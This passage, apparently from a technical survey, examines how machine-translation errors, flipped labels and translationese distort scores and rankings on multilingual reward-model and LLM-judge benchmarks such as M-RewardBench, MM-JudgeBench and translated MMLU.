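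These counts are small, and two errors in 100 items are compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 7%. The second annotator had also helped to edit the Slovak translations, and someone else might have attributed more disagreements to translation. Still, the Slovak study is a good reason not to treat all disagreement in M-RewardBench as translation error. If the same proportions held for Hindi, translation would account for about 3 percentage points of the original 15.9% disagreement.

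Wrong English labels are a separate problem. They make the benchmark worse in every language, including English, but don't create a gap between English and the others.

### What flipped labels do to scores

Suppose that a share e of the labels flips at random, and that an evaluator picks the truly better answer with probability a. It gets credit when it is right about an item with a correct label, or wrong about an item with a flipped one:

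observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.90 and e = 0.05, this gives 0.86, as in the earlier example. With e = 0.16, roughly the Hindi disagreement before refinement, it gives 0.756 + 0.016 = 0.772. A perfect evaluator would score only 1 − e, which is 0.84 in the second case.

| | 2% flipped | 5% flipped | 16% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of an evaluator that is right 90% of the time | 88.4% | 86.0% | 77.2% |
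| Score of an evaluator that is right 85% of the time | 83.6% | 81.5% | 73.8% |
| Gap between them | 4.8 points | 4.5 points | 3.4 points |

If translation reverses which answer is correct on a share e of the items, the measured gap between any two evaluators is multiplied by 1 − 2e. This hardly matters when e is 5%, but at 16% the gap shrinks by almost a third, and evaluators of similar accuracy become difficult to tell apart. If translation instead makes both answers to an item equally bad, an evaluator with 90% accuracy loses half as much as it would from a reversal, because it still picks the answer labeled correct about half the time.

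The formula for the effect of random flips, e(2a − 1), also gives a rough idea of how many flips M-RewardBench can contain. One recent judge, mR3-Qwen3-14B, scores 90.8% in English and 89.2% on the translated sets. If flips caused the entire loss of 1.6 points, e would be about 2%. The real rate could be higher if leaks or an easier selection of items raised the translated score, and one language could have many more flips than the average over all 22. But a rate of 5% in every language would lower this judge's score by about 4 points, which is hard to reconcile with its results.

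This also means that flipping 2% of the labels could account for most of the remaining gap between English and other languages for strong judges. A gap of one or two points therefore doesn't prove that these judges are worse outside English.

Flips that aren't random can also change the ranking of evaluators. Let f be the evaluator's true accuracy on the flipped items alone. Then

observed accuracy = a + e(1 − 2f)

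and an evaluator loses more if it is good at exactly the items whose labels are wrong. Take 1,000 items with 50 flipped labels, and two evaluators that are each right on 855 of the other 950. Evaluator A reads the translated text carefully and is right on 45 of the 50 flipped items. Evaluator B is right on 25 of them.

| | Truly right | Credited by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 855 + 45 = 900 (90%) | 855 + 5 = 860 (86%) |
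| Evaluator B | 855 + 25 = 880 (88%) | 855 + 25 = 880 (88%) |

The better evaluator now ranks second. This could happen in practice if B was trained on the English items and repeats the English choices, or if it relies on a surface feature such as length, which translation largely preserves. Two evaluators swap ranks when 2e times the difference in f exceeds the difference in true accuracy. Small flip rates can therefore reorder evaluators that are close in accuracy, but not those ten points apart.

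### Can better translation prevent flips?

Some of the errors above come from translating each piece of an item in isolation. A translator that sees "Wrong" without the question can't know that it is a moral judgment. Yukhymenko and colleagues therefore put the question and its answer options into the same request to a language model, with instructions about the target language's grammar. They also generate several translations of each item and use one of two methods to arrive at a final version:

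- Universal Self-Improvement asks a model to combine the best features of the candidates. With five candidates this takes six calls to a model.
- Translation Ranking has a model rank the candidates in several rounds and then correct the winner. Each candidate appears once in every position, because the model tends to favour some positions over others. With five candidates this takes 11 calls.

Gemini-2.5-Flash compared the new translations with those in Global-MMLU, an existing translation of a large knowledge test. Global-MMLU relies mostly on Google Translate, with people correcting part of the output. The model preferred the new Ukrainian version for 62% of the items and the old one for 14%. In Lithuanian the figures were 53% and 25%.

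Language models also scored higher on the new translations than on existing ones, by an average of 3.4 points on Winogrande, 2.4 on the science test ARC-Challenge, 1.6 on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag and 0.9 on MMLU. This is consistent with fewer flips, but Yukhymenko and colleagues didn't count wrong labels. A higher score also doesn't always mean a better translation, since removing clues that give away the answer should lower scores. On the Ukrainian Winogrande, Gemma-3-12B dropped from 61.9% to 58.0% while three lower-scoring models improved, perhaps because it had been better at using the gender endings.

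Professional translators still have an advantage in some cases. All four models that Yukhymenko and colleagues tested in Bulgarian scored 0.7 to 3.5 points higher on a professionally translated Winogrande than on the automatic translation, but scores were higher on the automatic translations of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.

Correcting an existing test can also make a large difference. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) corrected the translations in MGSM, a widely used set of translated mathematics problems, as well as details of how evaluators score the answers. The gap in scores between languages then effectively disappeared for the strongest systems, though the translation fixes account for only part of that change.

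People don't need to edit every automatic translation. Native speakers edited fewer than 5% of the translations for the Slovak tests. Šuppa and colleagues had three other speakers review 30 edited and 30 unedited items. The reviewers found that the edits had improved 28 of the 30 edited items, and the only fault they found in the unedited ones was a missing capital letter.

Checks that take less work find some errors and miss others. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* compares the numbers in all translations of an item. This takes almost no effort, but it would miss a switch from feet to metres if the number stayed the same. *μ²-Bench* uses back-translation, in which a system translates the question back into English and people compare it with the original, repeating the process until the meanings match. This works for the question about the fear of death. It would not reveal the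 Ukrainian gender leak, because the gendered ending disappears in English. The Nepali sentence about evidence would probably come back as good English, which would hide the error.

For sentences like that one, Nyachhyon and colleagues recommend translating each class of items separately and assigning the labels afterwards. A Nepali speaker has to judge each translated sentence, because separate batches don't help if everything in the "ungrammatical" batch automatically gets that label again.

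The same applies to preference items, where the newer methods add a risk. They instruct a model to produce the best possible text, which suits an exam question. But a rejected answer has to keep its faults, and a model that polishes it may remove what made it worse than the chosen answer.

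## Do translation errors change scores, rankings or both?

Translation errors usually lower scores by a few points. They rarely change the ranking of models whose scores are far apart, but they can easily reorder models with similar scores. Researchers have measured these effects by translating the same test with different translation systems, by comparing items with and without errors, and by correcting the errors and rerunning the test.

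### Changing the translator

Gureja and colleagues translated M-RewardBench with Google Translate and again with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker open translation model, then tested ten evaluators on both versions. Scores were 1 to 3 points higher on the Google Translate version, where the best score was 83.5%, compared with 81.2% on the NLLB version.

This effect is large, given that judges on this benchmark score only about 3 points lower in other languages than in English. With the weaker translator, that gap could have been up to twice as large. Gureja and colleagues expect Google Translate to come close to human quality, but they had no human translations to compare it with. If a still better translation added another point or two, much of the gap would disappear.

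Translation errors can change rankings only if they lower some evaluators' scores more than others'. The paper is unclear about which evaluators are affected most. It suggests that judges benefit most from better translation, but also that implicit reward models show the largest difference between the two versions.

*Lost in Translation* repeats the experiment with three translators. In its benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, each item has an image, a question about it and two answers, and only the text changes between the 25 languages. About half of the 60,000 items come from VL-RewardBench, an English benchmark with its own gold labels. The other half are questions about charts, with labels from GPT-5. The translator test uses only the VL-RewardBench items and only judges from the Qwen3-VL family. The table shows the results for the largest judge, which scores 69.6% in English.

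| Translator | Similarity to the English text (maximum 1) | Average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B | Gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.91 | 68.8% | About 1 point |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.88 | 64.4% | About 5 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.79 | 58.1% | About 12 points |

The judge is the same in all three rows, so someone who saw only the last row would badly underestimate its ability outside English. Flipped labels can't be the main reason for the fall in scores, because the weakest translator would have to flip about 28% more labels than the best one for them to explain it alone. The weakest translator probably also made many items hard to understand.

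Weak translation also exaggerates the differences between languages. For the smallest judge, Qwen3-VL-2B, the variance across languages rose from 1.6 with the best translator to 13.2 with the worst (a standard deviation of 1.3 points versus 3.6). A judge can therefore look much less consistent than it is because the translator is better at some languages than at others.

The ranking of the judges was the same with all three translators. *Lost in Translation* concludes that its findings about differences between languages reflect the judges and not the translator. That conclusion is reasonable for the ranking, but the size of the gap to English and the spread across languages depend on the translator.

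Even for rankings, this was a fairly easy test. The largest Qwen3-VL judge scores 14.5 points above the smallest, and members of one model family probably have similar weaknesses. The result is weak evidence about whether a classifier and a judge with almost equal scores would keep their order.

### What one error costs

Thellmann and colleagues estimated how much the errors in a single translation lower scores. They took questions from MMLU, ARC (a science test) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), which DeepL had translated from English into 20 European languages. Eight language models answered the questions in English and in translation, producing 4,993 answers to translated questions. Four other language models marked errors in the translations, and one of them, GPT-5.2, also marked problems in the English originals.

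Simply comparing questions with and without errors would be misleading. A long legal question gives the translator more opportunities for mistakes, but it is probably also harder to answer in any language. Thellmann and colleagues therefore used a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a correct answer depends on several things at once:

Pr(correct) = σ(β_T T + β_S S + β_EN y_EN + C)

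The function σ turns any number into a probability. T is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error, and otherwise 0. S is defined the same way for problems in the English original, and y_EN is 1 if the same model answered the English version correctly. C contains a separate adjustment for each language, test and model. The coefficient β_T shows how much a translation error matters when everything else in the formula is equal.

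A translation error was associated with a drop in accuracy of 5.6 to 7.5 points, depending on which model marked the errors. Among questions that the tested models had answered correctly in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. Problems in the English original were associated with a drop of about 3.5 points, but this could be due to chance.

Thellmann and colleagues estimated the effect on a whole test by multiplying the points lost to an error by the frequency of errors. Based on GPT-5.2's marks, 63% of the answers were to a translation with an error, and an error lowered the score by 6.76 points, so the overall loss is about 4.3 points. This estimate is quite uncertain because the confidence interval for the effect of an error runs from 3.1 to 10.6 points, which puts the overall loss between 2.0 and 6.7 points.

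Thellmann and colleagues also used the regression to predict how much each model's score would rise if none of the translations had errors. With GPT-5.2's marks, the predicted gain was only 2.0 to 2.5 points, and the confidence intervals included zero. The gain was 1.1 to 1.4 points with LLaMA-4's marks and 3.6 to 4.6 with Mistral-Large's. A loss of 1 to 5 points is a fairer summary than 4.3.

These numbers are correlations, and they could overstate or understate the effect of translation errors. The formula accounts for whether a model got the English question right, but not for how close it was to getting it wrong. If errors are more common in difficult questions, some of their apparent effect is due to the difficulty. The automatic error marks are also unreliable. In a sample of 225 items, five automatic systems hardly agreed on which translations contained any error (0.04 on a scale where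 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random mistakes in the marks would make the effect of translation errors look smaller than it is.

The regression also treats all errors alike. A clumsy phrase may be harmless, but in a Slovene version of a question about morality, the answer options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" have become identical, so no model can tell them apart.

### Correcting the errors

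An earlier study, *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (Plaza, Melero and colleagues, 2024), measured the effect of errors more directly. It translated 1,194 MMLU questions into Spanish, once with Azure Translator and once with ChatGPT, and gave GPT-4 the English and both Spanish versions. Two experts then checked the questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly in English but not in Spanish, corrected the translations and retested GPT-4 on them. The table shows the combined results for the study's three MMLU subjects.

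| Number of questions | Azure Translator | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in Spanish (93 were wrong in English) | 141 | 134 |
| Right in English but wrong in Spanish | 69 | 57 |
| Of these, had a translation problem | 59 | 25 |
| Of these, right after correction | 34 | 16 |

With Azure's translation, GPT-4 scored 4.0 points lower in Spanish than in English, and correcting the translation errors recovered 2.8 of those points. With ChatGPT's translation, GPT-4 scored 3.4 points lower, and correcting the errors recovered 1.3. Translation errors therefore explained most of the gap with Azure's translation but less than half with ChatGPT's, for the same model and the same questions.

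Some of the errors are easy to fix. Azure translated the name of the painter John Constable as "Juan Alguacil", using a Spanish word for constable, and GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds instead. Other errors have no good solution, because phrases such as "American multiplication table", once used for the growth of the US population, have no Spanish equivalent.

The study also shows that counting translation errors isn't enough to measure their effect on scores. GPT-4 failed 59 questions that had a problem in Azure's translation, and it still got 25 of them wrong after the correction. Even the 34 it then got right may overstate the effect, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. Plaza and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new answers may have been right by chance.

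That study tested only GPT-4, so it can't show whether corrections change rankings. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* gives results for eleven models on the original and corrected versions of MGSM, the set of translated mathematics problems. It also separates translation errors from mistakes in extracting the models' answers.

GPT-5 originally scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. Ten of these points came from the scoring program rather than the translation, because the program read numbers in English format and so took the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. Correcting the questions then reduced the remaining gap from 7.6 points to 1.2.

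*Mind the Gap... or Not?* compares scores on the original and corrected questions using the same improved scoring program, so the differences reflect the corrections alone. Each of the eleven models gained an average of 5.3 to 6.8 points across the ten languages other than English. About 4 of these points probably come from better translation, since the researchers also clarified 22 of the English questions and English scores rose by almost 2 points.

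The gains were similar enough to leave the ranking mostly intact. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.93, and the four weakest models kept their places. But the top seven models, which had been within 2 points of each other, all changed places. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, moved from third to first. Gains varied more within a single language. In Telugu they ranged from 4.8 to 9.6 points, although chance affects these figures more because each language has only 250 questions.

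The corrections may have slightly favoured the stronger models. The researchers looked for questions that most strong models got wrong, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate them until models could solve them. This method misses translation errors that don't prevent strong models from answering correctly. One German problem had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday", but most models inferred the intended meaning and solved it.

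### Does every system lose the same amount?

A weaker model might well have failed the German problem, but no model can distinguish two identical Slovene answer options. Rankings are reliable if most errors lower every system's score equally, but not if good systems can work around many of them.

Thellmann and colleagues conclude that translation errors lower all models' scores by about the same amount. They used their regression to predict how the eight models would rank without translation errors, and the predicted ranking was almost identical to the observed one (Spearman correlation above 0.999).

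This is much weaker evidence than it appears, because all eight models share one β_T and the regression therefore can't detect whether an error hurts some models more than others. The predicted drop in accuracy still varies a little because of the shape of σ. With GPT-5.2's marks, β_T is −0.41, so an error lowers accuracy by about 10 points for a model at 50% and about 4 points for a model at 90%. But this has almost no effect on the order of models that answer the same questions, so the stable ranking is largely a consequence of how the regression works. Testing whether errors change the ranking would require a separate error effect for each model.

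The MGSM results are better evidence because the models answered the corrected questions. They suggest that penalties are similar across models, differing by a point or two.

It's harder to say what this means for reward models, because a preference item contains two answers and the effect of an error depends on which one it is in. An error in the chosen answer makes the item harder or flips the label. An error in the rejected answer may make the item easier by making a bad answer worse. Some of these effects will cancel out, so the average drop in score could be smaller than the 6 to 8 points that Thellmann and colleagues found for question answering. But long answers give a translator more text to get wrong, and in Chat-Hard a small change in meaning may remove the difference between the two answers.

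Evaluators also vary more than the systems in these studies, which were all language models answering questions. On M-RewardBench, classifiers and implicit reward models lose about 5 points more than judges do, and we don't know how much of this difference is due to poor translation. If even a quarter of it is, poor translation lowers their scores by over a point more than it lowers judges' scores.

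That would be enough to change some rankings. Gemma 2 9B, a judge, is 0.4 points ahead of the classifier URM Llama 3.1 8B on M-RewardBench, so a slightly better translation could reverse their order. It almost certainly wouldn't close the gap between either of them and GPT-4 Turbo, which is about 7 points ahead. As a rough rule, translation errors probably won't reverse the order of models several points apart, but they could when the gap is one or two points, especially between different kinds of evaluator.

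### Translation can also make items easier

In the results so far, better translations led to higher scores. But a translation can also raise scores by making the text easier than natural text.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that assign a probability to each of several options, for example to decide whether a request is harmful. Each model received the same items from XNLI and Belebele (a reading comprehension test) in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation.

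| Test | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| Belebele | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |

The models scored higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, and 12 of these differences were statistically significant. The choice of translation greatly changed the gap with English. In Vietnamese, for example, XNLI scores were 14.4 points below English with the human translation but only 5.0 points below with the language model's.

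Du and colleagues think that the language model's translations stay closer to the English wording, which makes them easier for these models than text that a person wrote or translated. If so, a benchmark translated by a language model will make the gap to English look too small.

This is plausible, but there is another explanation for XNLI. Agrawal and colleagues found that native speakers recovered fewer of the original labels from XNLI's professional translations into Hindi and Urdu than from Google's, so the higher scores may partly reflect fewer translation errors. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

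For M-RewardBench, this means that we can't even be sure whether a good human translation would raise or lower the scores.

### What a gap to English can mean

A reported gap between languages combines the system's weakness with the effects of translation and scoring. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these. They machine-translated a test in which AI agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone, such as managing emails and calendars. Seven agents scored 8.8 to 18.4 points lower in ten other languages than in English.

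Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of this gap to real failures by the agents, 35% to translation defects and 10% to mistakes by the automatic grader. We can't apply these percentages to reward models, because a preference item is too different from a phone task, but the same three causes exist in reward model benchmarks. For instance, MM-JudgeBench counts a verdict as wrong if the scoring program can't parse it, so a judge that makes more formatting mistakes in Bengali will appear to have worse judgment in that language.

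Translation alone could produce the average gap of 3 points for judges on M-RewardBench, so the gap isn't good evidence that they are worse outside English. A gap close to zero isn't good evidence of equal ability either, because easy translations can hide a real weakness.

A better method is to compare how much different judges' scores drop on the same translations. On the VL-RewardBench part of MM-JudgeBench, GPT-5 scores 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh, the language in which most judges do worst, so the Kazakh translations must preserve most of the information needed for judging. Qwen3-VL-32B drops from 69.6% to 62.0% on the same items, so translations too poor for any judge to use are unlikely to explain most of its drop.

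The same reasoning applies to M-RewardBench. GPT-4 Turbo's average score over the four categories is about 2 points lower than in English, and URM Llama 3.1 8B's is almost 10 points lower. If the translations had ruined a large share of the items, GPT-4 Turbo's score should have dropped much more.

URM's larger loss still has two possible explanations. The model may be bad at judging answers in other languages, or it may only be bad at handling flaws in machine translation. The difference matters to a developer whose users write ordinary Hindi, but scores on translated items alone can't show which explanation is right.

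## Do judges react to the style of translated text?

A translation can be free of errors and still not read like something a native speaker would write. The idiomatic Swedish for "a silly thing happened" is "något fånigt hände" (something silly happened), but a translator who follows the English closely may write "en fånig sak hände". The second version is an example of translationese, the wording and structure typical of translated text. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, stress that translationese isn't generally a sign of poor translation. Translated texts also tend to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional than texts originally written in the language.

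Correcting errors in a translated test set doesn't remove translationese, the style typical of translated text. If an evaluator favors or penalizes that style, its scores on translated items may differ from its scores on ordinary text, even when every label is correct.

### Earlier evidence from other tests

An early case arose in tests of machine translation, where some source texts had themselves been translated from the target language. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, recommended leaving such texts out because their unusual features can distort the results.

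Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, found a related problem in XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Professional translators had translated the two sentences of each item separately, so a word that appears in both English sentences could become two different words in Spanish. Models trained on English items tend to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. On average across the translated versions, the multilingual model XLM-R chose "follows" for 27% of the items, although it was the correct answer for 33%.

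Artetxe and colleagues then trained the same model on English text that a machine had translated into Finnish and back. Its average accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.2%. To check whether this gain depended on the test being translated, they had native speakers write 2,490 new items in Spanish, which professionals then translated into English. Training on the back-translated text raised accuracy on the English translations from 77.5% to 78.8%, but did not help on the Spanish originals (81.0% before, 80.8% after). Artetxe and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated the gap between English and other languages on XNLI.

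Artetxe and colleagues distinguish this effect from translationese, because it comes from translating parts of an item without their context. It could still affect preference items, which consist of a prompt and at least two answers that a builder may translate separately.

*Translation Deserves Better* (2024) studied questions about images. Native speakers checked 200 questions that a model trained on human-written English had answered correctly in human-written English but got wrong when they were machine-translated from Korean into English. They found no serious translation error in more than 60% of the translations. This share doesn't show how often style matters in general, because the sample included only questions that a second model, trained on machine-translated text, had answered correctly.

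These results show that models can react to translated wording even when the translation has no errors. But most of the models were much smaller than today's judges, and none was judging answers.

### Human text against its back-translation

The most direct evidence on judges comes from Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built DIBJudge. They show a judge a query with two answers, a human text and a back-translation of it, which a machine has translated into another language and back. The answers differ in length by at most 5%, so length shouldn't decide the choice. The main test uses 200 items from the reading comprehension benchmark Belebele in each of 30 languages, ten each at high, medium and low resource levels.

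The judge sees each pair twice, in both orders, because judges often favour the first or second position. Zhang and colleagues then calculate what they call bias severity:

bias severity = pairs in which the judge picks the machine version both times / pairs in which it picks the same version both times

Suppose a judge sees 200 pairs, each in both orders. It picks the machine version both times in 60 pairs and the human version both times in 90, and its choice changes with the order in the other 50. Its bias severity is the machine version's share of the 150 consistent choices, 60/150, or 0.40. A value of 0.5 means that the judge's consistent choices favour neither version.

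Bias severity excludes inconsistent choices, so it can make a weak preference look strong. For example, a judge scores 0.8 if it picks the machine version both times in 8 pairs, the human version both times in 2, and a different version each time in the other 190.

Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o shows minimal bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones. They also ran a harder version of the test, in which the machine text contains a deliberate error, such as the wrong option marked as correct. They added texts from Aya (open-ended instructions and answers) and XL-Sum (news summaries). The table shows the base model's average bias severity in the harder version, before any training to reduce the bias.

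| Source of the texts | High-resource languages | Medium-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| XL-Sum | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.172 |
| Aya | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.272 |

In all three datasets, bias severity rises as the resource level falls. But every average is well below 0.5, so the judge usually picks the human text, as it should when the other answer contains an error. Even the highest value for a single language, Yoruba in Aya, is 0.472.

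### A liking for translated style, or weak reading?

A judge that reads a language poorly guesses more often, and this alone would raise its bias severity. Suppose a judge with no preference for translated style finds the error in half of the pairs and guesses in the rest, making the same guess in both orders. It will pick the machine version in a quarter of all pairs, which gives a bias severity of 0.25, close to the low-resource average for Aya.

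The test with deliberate errors therefore can't distinguish a preference for translationese from a failure to notice mistakes. Values clearly above 0.5 would be much better evidence of a preference, since guessing can't explain them.

Zhang and colleagues' Chinese examples raise another doubt. In the Aya and XL-Sum examples with deliberate errors, the "machine" answer matches the human one word for word except for the error. In the Aya example, both answers recommend a moderate intake of oil, but the human one says this avoids too much fat, while the machine one says it promotes fat intake. If the other items look like this, these results measure how often the judge misses an error, not how it reacts to style. The Belebele example, however, does keep the back-translated wording.

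The examples without deliberate errors also look a little odd. For example, the machine version of the Aya answer uses literary Chinese words, such as "乃" for "is", that a modern writer would rarely use in a plain answer about cooking oil. A judge that prefers this version may be reacting to its formal tone.

### Were the human texts originals?

Another weakness of Belebele is that it is a translated dataset. Kunz and colleagues list it among those that researchers use because they often have no practical alternative, and Zhang and colleagues describe the human texts in their tests as "human-authored or high-quality translated" references. In languages other than English, the Belebele test therefore mostly compares a professional translation with a machine-made version of it. Both may contain translationese, so we can't infer from the result whether judges prefer translated text to natively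 written text.

Aya and XL-Sum largely avoid this problem. Fluent speakers wrote answers for Aya, and XL-Sum takes its summaries from the BBC's news services in many languages, although some of those stories may have started out in English. Bias severity also differs more by resource level in these two datasets. It is about three times as high in low-resource as in high-resource languages in Aya and 2.4 times as high in XL-Sum, compared with 1.6 times in Belebele. However, these are the results for answers with deliberate errors, and the examples suggest that the flawed answers from Aya and XL-Sum may not contain translationese. None of the three datasets therefore gives a clean comparison between native and translated style.

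### Closeness to English and predictability

Zhang and colleagues also found that one can partly predict when the judge will pick the machine version, which random guessing wouldn't explain. They propose two factors.

The first is closeness to English. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called representations, at each of its layers. Zhang and colleagues measure how similar a text's representations are to the average for English text, then subtract the machine version's similarity from the human version's. A negative result means the machine version is closer to English, and the judge picks it more often in such pairs.

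The second factor is how predictable each version is to the model, measured as the average surprise per word or word piece given an English translation. If the average surprise is 1.8 for the machine version and 2.4 for the human one, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the machine version is more predictable, and the machine versions that the judge prefers tend to have low ratios.

These correlations may partly reflect differences between languages. In a low-resource language, the judge may choose the machine version more often because it is weak in that language, and the machine version may also be more predictable because the model was trained on little natural text in that language. If the analysis pools all languages, predictability will then correlate with the judge's choices even if it never influences them.

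DIBJudge partly tests the explanation. Its training pushes information about the two factors into a separate component, which the judge doesn't use for its verdicts. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced bias severity in low-resource languages from 0.266 to 0.164 on Aya and from 0.168 to 0.069 on XL-Sum. This suggests that the factors contribute to the bias, but the extra training may also have made the judge better at spotting deliberate errors.

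Closeness to English in this sense is different from a preference for answers in English. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) gave four judges pairs of equivalent answers, one in English and one in Chinese. All four chose the Chinese answer more often than the English one when they didn't declare a tie.

Kunz and colleagues provide independent evidence on predictability. They collected 600 film and television subtitles whose machine translations into Swedish showed signs of translationese, and a native speaker wrote a more idiomatic version of each. They then tested 16 language models with up to 12 billion parameters, which assigned a higher probability to the native speaker's version in 46% to 58% of the pairs, depending on the model. These results are poor, since many of the machine translations contain real errors, but they are closer to no preference than to a strong preference for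 translationese.

The models preferred literal wording much more strongly when they also saw the English sentence, favouring the native speaker's version in only 32% to 49% of the pairs. Most items in M-RewardBench don't show the evaluator an English original, but half of its translation-judging items do. If judges behave like these models, a preference for literal wording is most likely to matter for those items.

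However, the probability a judge assigns to a text differs from its verdict, and a judge may recognize good Swedish that it would be unlikely to write. Implicit reward models score an answer by how much training has changed its probability. This should cancel part of the effect, because a preference for translationese that was already in the reference model doesn't affect the score.

### One translated answer or two

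Translated style matters to a benchmark mainly when it changes an evaluator's scores for the two answers by different amounts. In the earlier train example, the classifier scored the chosen answer 2.1 and the rejected one 1.3. The next table uses invented numbers to show what happens if the classifier also adds points for translated style.

| Effect of translated style | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Result |
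|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.3 | Right, by 0.8 |
| Both answers gain 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | Right, by 0.8 |
| Chosen gains 0.2, rejected gains 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | Right, by 0.3 |
| Only the rejected answer gains 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | Wrong |
| Only the chosen answer gains 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 | Right, by 1.7 |

M-RewardBench translates both answers with the same system, so a judge's general preference for translated style should mostly cancel out. A result from Zhou and colleagues shows that even a large score shift can leave the ranking intact. For a prompt about why free speech leads to hate speech, the rejected answer scores −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, yet the reward model ranks the chosen answer higher in both languages. That shift comes from changing the language, so it's an inference that a style shift would cancel in the same way.

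In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, judges changed 10.7% to 14.4% of their verdicts when both answers were replaced with equivalent versions in another language. Style could be one cause, but so could translation errors and the judges' weaker ability in Chinese.

Translation may also affect M-RewardBench's categories unevenly, though the studies above didn't test this. In many Safety items, the chosen answer is a refusal. Refusals are often short and formulaic, while a long harmful answer can pick up more translationese. A judge that scores translationese higher would then slightly favour the harmful answer. In Chat-Hard, the chosen answer often follows the prompt more closely than the rejected one does. If the prompt and the chosen answer are translated separately and lose words they shared, an evaluator that relies on such overlap will rate the chosen answer as less relevant. Both effects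 would mainly change verdicts on pairs that the evaluator scores almost equally.

The danger is much greater when a benchmark pairs a natively written answer with a translated one. If the translated answer is always the rejected one, a judge that likes translationese will score too low, while one that dislikes it can score very well without checking the content. Judges do have the information needed to detect translation. When Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on an ordinary judge's internal representations, it could tell human from machine-translated text 82.4% of the time. A high score on such a benchmark could therefore mean only that the judge recognizes machine translation.

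Benchmark builders can avoid the worst of this by giving both answers in a pair the same origin. Artetxe and colleagues recommend writing the items separately in every language or, when translating from English, translating each item as a whole. To measure the remaining effect, one could take natively written pairs and back-translate the chosen answer, the rejected answer or both. If the effect of translated style cancels out when both answers share it, verdicts should change when only one answer is back-translated but stay mostly the same when both are.

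## What do translated English questions leave out?

Even with correct labels and natural wording, a translated test set can be a poor test of an evaluator in Turkish or Vietnamese, because all its questions were first written in English. Some may require knowledge that matters mainly in English-speaking countries. The set also lacks questions that only a Turkish speaker would think to ask.

### What M-RewardBench removed

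Some of the items that Gureja and colleagues removed depended on English spelling, vocabulary or grammar. One prompt asked for two rhymes for "moon", and the chosen answer was "Soon, Loon". In Spanish, "moon" is "luna" and "soon" is "pronto", so a correct translation of the answer would no longer rhyme. Another prompt asked for a new language with words such as "IL9op", which mix letters and numbers. The researchers also removed some requests about software, such as Excel functions, because machine translation didn't handle them well enough.

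Removing these items protects the labels, but it also takes out questions that require good knowledge of a particular language. The Excel items could have been useful, because the German version of Excel calls the SUM function SUMME, and a good answer for a German user has to take this into account. A Spanish speaker could quickly replace the rhyme item, since "cuna" (cradle) and "fortuna" both rhyme with "luna". But a Spanish rhyme has no exact counterpart in Korean, so the items would no longer be parallel. A benchmark with the same items in every language leaves little room for skills that differ between languages.

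Nearly all the missing items come from the two chat categories, so most of the loss is in ordinary conversation. M-RewardBench adds only the translation-judging items and has nothing like MM-Eval's linguistics items. Gureja and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't explicitly test cultural preferences.

### How much Western knowledge a translated test can require

The remaining items are in the benchmark because they can be translated, and they may not matter to speakers of each language. The best evidence on how much English-centred content a translated test can retain comes from MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects.

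For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 50 English questions from each subject and mark whether a correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three people reviewed each question, and a mark counted if half or more of them chose it. The study calls a question culturally sensitive if at least one mark counted and culturally agnostic if none did.

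| Subject group | Questions reviewed | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2% |
| Total | 2,850 | 792 | 28% |

(The paper's text gives 30 sensitive questions for science, technology and mathematics, but only 23 fits the total.)

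Most of the sensitive questions are about the West. Of those marked with a single culture, 86.5% concern Western culture, 4% South Asian culture and 1.1% African culture. Of the questions about Western culture, 73.9% require knowledge of the United States. Of the sensitive questions marked with a single region, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. The paper's introduction exaggerates slightly in describing all 28% as requiring knowledge of Western cultures, since that figure includes questions about other parts of the world.

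Some of this content is easy to miss. The annotators marked every question they reviewed in the Moral Scenarios subject, whose instructions refer to moral standards in the US. Even a perfect Hindi translation of such a question is still about American morals, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model knows anything about Indian ones.

The 28% figure doesn't apply to M-RewardBench. Half of that benchmark is mathematics and code, where the share is probably close to the 2% in the table. The share could be much higher in the chat and safety items, but MMLU's exam questions are too different from them to give a useful estimate.

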